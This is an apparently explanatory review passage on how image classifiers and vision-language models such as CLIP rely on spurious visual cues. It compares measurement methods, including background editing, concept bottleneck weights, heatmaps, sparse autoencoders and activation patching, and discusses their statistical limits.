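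The table shows Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings agree completely. "Tendency to say yes" is the model's average probability of "yes" for unrelated absent objects.

| Test | Models | Reliance and errors | Tendency to say yes and errors | Reliance and errors, tendency held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 18 used to design the score | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
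| DASH-B | 9 held out | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| SCAM | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| SCAM | 9 held out | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

On COCO, subtracting each model's tendency to say yes from its error rate raised the Pearson correlation with reliance from 0.75 to 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.96. The sticker result of 0.93 is also strong, and the researchers fixed their predictions before the held-out models answered any test question. But six of those nine models share an architecture, and the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.00. The DASH-B result is less favourable, because the tendency to say yes predicted the held-out models' errors almost perfectly and reliance did not improve the prediction, although nine models are too few to be conclusive.

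These correlations compare whole models and are weaker for individual objects, so a model's average reliance on context does not show whether it uses trees to recognise mountain bikes.

A model's reliance on one cue is also a poor guide to its reliance on another. The correlation between reliance on scene context and reliance on pasted text was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Even between two kinds of text, the correlation was negative. Reliance on a pasted sentence that denies an object is present had a correlation of −0.50 with the errors caused by SCAM's stickers. A model that passes a test with trees may therefore still fail one with roads or written words.

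Most of these experiments used models that answer questions, but one also covered CLIP-type classifiers. Mohammad and Younis swapped the backgrounds of Waterbirds images for ten models, including two versions of CLIP. As a control, they swapped in another background of the original kind. The swaps barely changed accuracy, which is surprising given the low worst-group accuracy that other papers report for unadapted CLIP. Perhaps CLIP tends to predict one of the two labels whatever the background. That would lower accuracy in some groups even if CLIP didn't rely on land or water, and a reader comparing accuracy between groups could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

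### When reliance picks the better model

Mohammad and Younis then used reliance to choose a model for new photographs without running any candidate on them. They scored each model by multiplying its reliance by the estimated share of questions on which the cue misleads, then adding its ordinary error rate. They registered their predictions in advance and tested them on new images from three collections, with misleading cues in 80% of the questions.

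On Objects365 and OpenImages, the model with the best score had an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. On COCO, the two choices had nearly equal error rates, at 6.4% and 6.6%, although the researchers had predicted an improvement there too.

The score failed on COCO, the collection on which reliance had originally been measured. COCO's misleading questions were easy. All 21 candidates answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% for OpenImages. Read as a prediction, the score implied an average error of 35.2% on the new COCO images, but the actual figure was 7.7%. One reason may be that when someone digitally erases a mouse from a desk, the remaining surroundings may suggest a mouse more strongly than those of a desk that never had one.

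A reliance score can therefore rank models well but badly misestimate how many errors a cue will cause. Only accuracy on natural photographs can measure that. Reliance alone is also a poor basis for choosing a model, because models make errors for other reasons too. Across 42 test sets and 18 models, choosing a model only by the errors expected from the cue gave an error rate 6.9 points above that of the best available model. The gap was 4.3 points when choosing by ordinary error and about 1.4 points when choosing by the combined score.

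### Replacing the whole background

For their COVAR collection, Agarwal and colleagues replaced nearly everything in each picture except the object. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used the image editor Emu2 to place each object in 20 settings, including a snowy landscape, a railway track and a living room. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on the resulting 33,000 images was 52.2%, on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs.

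The drop varied widely between categories. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live beside streams). The average drop would therefore be a poor estimate of the drop in any one category.

It isn't clear how much of the 23.8 points comes from the editing itself, because the comparison is between original and edited images, with no placebo edits. Emu2 was instructed to keep the foreground intact, but it may still have altered fine details such as a lizard's scales. The results for chimpanzees and warplanes show that editing doesn't lower accuracy by the same amount in every category. But chimpanzees and warplanes have distinctive shapes, whereas CLIP has to tell an alligator lizard from several other lizards, so a slight loss of detail could matter much more.

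Agarwal and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in other versions of CLIP and concluded that the background effects come mainly from the dataset and its categories. But a badly edited image of a lizard would be hard for every version to recognise, so the similarity does not rule out editing artefacts.

The kinds of mistakes CLIP made are better evidence that the background affects its answers. For objects shown on railway tracks, its most frequent answers included "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the objects were unrelated to trains. It also mistook a spider on a beach for a crab. Damage from editing would not obviously make CLIP mistake objects on railway tracks for trains, so the content of the background must explain some of the drop in accuracy.

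Using heatmaps, they attribute 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background. That is about 7.5% of all the images, which would explain less than a third of the drop in accuracy even if the original photographs had no such errors. The rest could come from damage done by the editing or from the loss of a helpful background, which a heatmap of the edited image cannot show.

COVAR already contains most of the data needed for a better estimate. Every category appears in all 20 settings, and for some categories one of these is the usual setting, such as snow for polar bears. Emu2 generated the snow too, so comparing polar bears on edited snow with polar bears on other edited backgrounds would largely separate the effect of the background from the effect of editing. If accuracy were 95% on the originals, 85% on edited snow and 60% on the other edited backgrounds, editing would account for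 10 points of the drop and the unusual backgrounds for another 25. The published drops average over all 20 settings, including usual ones such as a savanna for zebras and railway tracks for locomotives, so they may understate the effect of unusual backgrounds.

The placebo result of Mohammad and Younis does not apply to COVAR, because filling a small patch changes an image much less than generating a new scene. In COVAR's own limited check, shifting the edited images horizontally or vertically and filling the exposed border with Stable Diffusion lowered accuracy only from 52.2% to 51.7%. A strip of generated pixels at the edge therefore seems harmless, but this is weak evidence about the effect of generated pixels around the subject, such as a slug.

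### What concept bottleneck weights measure

Other researchers have looked for reliance in a model's internal quantities. Tian and colleagues claim that vision-language models rely heavily on spurious attributes, and their main evidence comes from the concept bottleneck model that SAP also uses to select attributes. Its prediction for image *x* is

$$P(c\mid x)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(g\,W^{\top}\big)_c,\qquad g=\phi_I(x)\,\mathcal{E}^{\top}$$

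Each row of $\mathcal{E}$ is the text vector of one attribute, *g* lists how well the image matches each attribute, and *W* contains the learned weights.

For "personal laptop", the spurious attributes (mouse, coffee, charger and worktable) had an average weight of 77%, compared with 47% for all the attributes generated for that category. The gap was 27 to 32 percentage points in all four categories listed. Two of the three most heavily weighted attributes were "sea" and "lake" for fireboats, and "grass" and "path" for park benches.

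Part of this gap comes from how SAP selects spurious attributes. It classifies a non-core attribute as spurious only if its weight is high enough, so low-weight ones count towards the average for all attributes but not the average for spurious ones. It would be fairer to compare the core attributes with all the non-core ones, whatever their weight.

The weights are also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to the weight of "trees" for every category would raise its weight for mountain bikes from 0.4 to 1.4 without changing any prediction, because every category's score would rise by the same amount and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Training reaches one of these equivalent solutions, depending on details such as the starting values. The *difference* between the weights of "trees" for mountain bikes and for racing bikes would be more informative, because it is the same in all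 of them.

Even that difference need not measure how the classifier uses trees, because the attribute scores are correlated. CLIP's match with "wheels" may rise when there are trees in the picture, since its training photographs often showed bicycles outdoors. Suppose the scores respond as follows:

| Attribute score | Effect of a bicycle in the picture | Effect of trees in the picture |
|---|---|---|
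| "wheels" | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| "trees" | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Suppose one classifier's weights, relative to a rival category, are 1 for "wheels" and 0 for "trees". Trees in the picture still raise its score for "mountain bike" by 0.5, so it relies on trees even though the word has no weight. Another classifier has weights of 2 and −1. A bicycle raises its score by 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, while trees change it by 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0, so trees have no effect on its score despite the substantial weight on the word. A negative weight on a near-synonym such as "forest" can likewise cancel out a large *positive* weight on "trees".

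The bottleneck's weights may not describe what CLIP itself relies on. The bottleneck is a new classifier trained on labelled photographs, and CLIP does not use it when comparing an image with a description. In *From What to How*, linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were more prone to shortcuts than CLIP itself, so the bottleneck may exaggerate how much CLIP depends on a mouse or a lake.

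Still, the weights can help researchers choose which cues to test, which they can't do from low accuracy on counter-examples alone. The next step would be to edit the mouse out of photographs of laptops.

### Heatmaps before and after treatment

Tian and colleagues also compare heatmaps made with and without SAS, their method of training on extra pictures of the cue. With SAS, the highlighted area moves from the cutlery to the chocolate cake, from the mouse to the laptop and from the branches to the tree frog. These are selected examples, and Tian and colleagues don't report how often the highlighted area moved this way or towards the background.

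A shift in a heatmap can also occur when the effect of the background has not changed. The method of Agarwal and colleagues shows how. Hiding region *k* lowers the image's similarity to the category name by $\Delta s_k$, and the region's weight in the heatmap is

$$w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_{j}\Delta s_j}$$

Suppose that hiding the bicycle and hiding the trees each lower the similarity by 0.04, so each gets half the weight. After treatment, hiding the bicycle lowers the similarity by 0.12, while hiding the trees still lowers it by 0.04. The trees add as much to the similarity as before, but they now get only a quarter of the weight, so the heatmap seems to have moved to the bicycle. Reporting the drops in similarity for the correct category and for its closest rival would avoid this problem.

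Different heatmap methods also highlight different regions for the same model. Agarwal and colleagues compared several by replacing the most highlighted pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and tracking CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy should fall quickly if the highlighted regions matter to the model's predictions. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for their method, 0.25 for the next best and 0.38 for a map of the model's raw attention. This test measures how changing the image affects the model, but noise can disrupt recognition whichever pixels it replaces.

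A similar test would make the comparison with and without SAS more convincing. The researchers could remove the mouse beside a laptop from an image, separately remove an equally large patch of empty desk, and record how much each edit changes the score with and without SAS.

Heatmaps have one clear advantage over accuracy in that they can raise suspicion about correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP correctly labels as a water ouzel, with the heatmap highlighting the water around the bird. This counts as a success when measuring accuracy. But the heatmap doesn't show whether CLIP would have mislabeled the bird on dry land.

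### Searching for cues nobody thought of

All these methods need a list of suspected cues or someone to interpret a highlighted region. *From What to How* searched CLIP's image representation for unexpected cues directly. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few reusable parts:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\varepsilon(\mathbf{x})$$

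Here $\mathbf{x}$ is CLIP's summary of the image after its last transformer block, each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a component, $a_i$ is its strength in this image, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the sum does not reproduce. The autoencoder had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active in any one image. To interpret a component, the researchers chose the text label that most closely matched the images that activated it most strongly.

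They then estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity *y* between an image and a category description:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A component's estimated contribution approximates the effect of switching that component off and leaving the rest alone. In a check on ImageNet, switching components off in order of estimated contribution lowered the similarity faster than switching them off at random, so the estimates reflect what the model computes.

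The search flagged components that contributed strongly but did not match any expected label well, and components whose contribution to a new image was more than three standard deviations above their average in a reference set. In several versions of CLIP, it found hundreds of surprising components, linked to words with two meanings, compound nouns, text visible in the image and peculiarities of the dataset. On images of skin lesions, it found that a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors was using background features. Correcting this made the classifier more robust.

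This goes further than bottleneck weights, because it concerns the similarity that CLIP uses to classify. But switching off a "trees" component is different from removing the trees from the photograph, since other components may also carry information about them. Each contribution also refers to only one category, so a component that raises the similarity to "mountain bike" and "racing bike" equally can contribute a lot to both without affecting the choice between them. Only accuracy on suitable photographs can show whether an unexpected component does much harm in practice.

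### Following a cue through the layers

A cue also becomes harder to isolate as a network processes the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in two image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They did not test CLIP. They ran each classifier on an original image and on a version without the cue, then transplanted part of the second run into the first. At layer *l*, the combined state is

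$$\tilde h_l=(1-M_l)\odot h_l^{+}+M_l\odot h_l^{-}$$

where $h_l^{+}$ comes from the original image, $h_l^{-}$ from the version without the cue, and the mask $M_l$ selects the positions where the cue was. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The result is summarised by

$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_{l,c}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

in which $z_c(x)$ is the original score of the predicted class, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ its score without the cue and $z_{l,c}$ its score after the transplant. For example, suppose the score is 8 with a water background and 5 without it. A transplant at an early layer that lowers it to 5.3 gives $W_l=0.9$, so it has undone most of the cue's effect. If a transplant at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1.

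Wang and Lu found that the cue's effect usually spreads out before it becomes impossible to undo at its original position. Between 86% and 93% of the image-cue pairs reached a lasting stage at which the local transplant no longer worked. This stage began at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the classifier and dataset. These percentages cover only pairs in which the cue had a clear effect.

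The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to replacing the cue's internal states at a late layer, which no longer removes the cue's effect. Removing the cue from the *input image* does remove its effect by definition, because $W_l$ is measured against that edit. Some failure at late layers is inevitable, since many vision transformers compute their answer from a separate summary position, and changing the other positions after the last layer can't affect it. The informative finding is how early in the network the replacement stops working.

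If CLIP's image encoder behaves similarly, its final vector has no single "tree" entry that an adapter could delete. A method that works on the final vector would have to suppress a pattern spread across many entries, which is closer to switching off a component.

Wang and Lu also report accuracy after removing the cue from the input. On Waterbirds, averaged over the two classifiers, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% where the background matched the class, and from 96.8% to 94.1% overall. This is a milder form of the pattern in the earlier bicycle example.

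In the same experiment, the predictions after removal still differed from the cue-free reference predictions by 36% of the original distance. Identical images would have produced no difference, so presumably the two edits filled the background differently and the choice of replacement affected the predictions. A measurement of reliance based on a single replacement background would include that effect, and averaging over several would reduce it.
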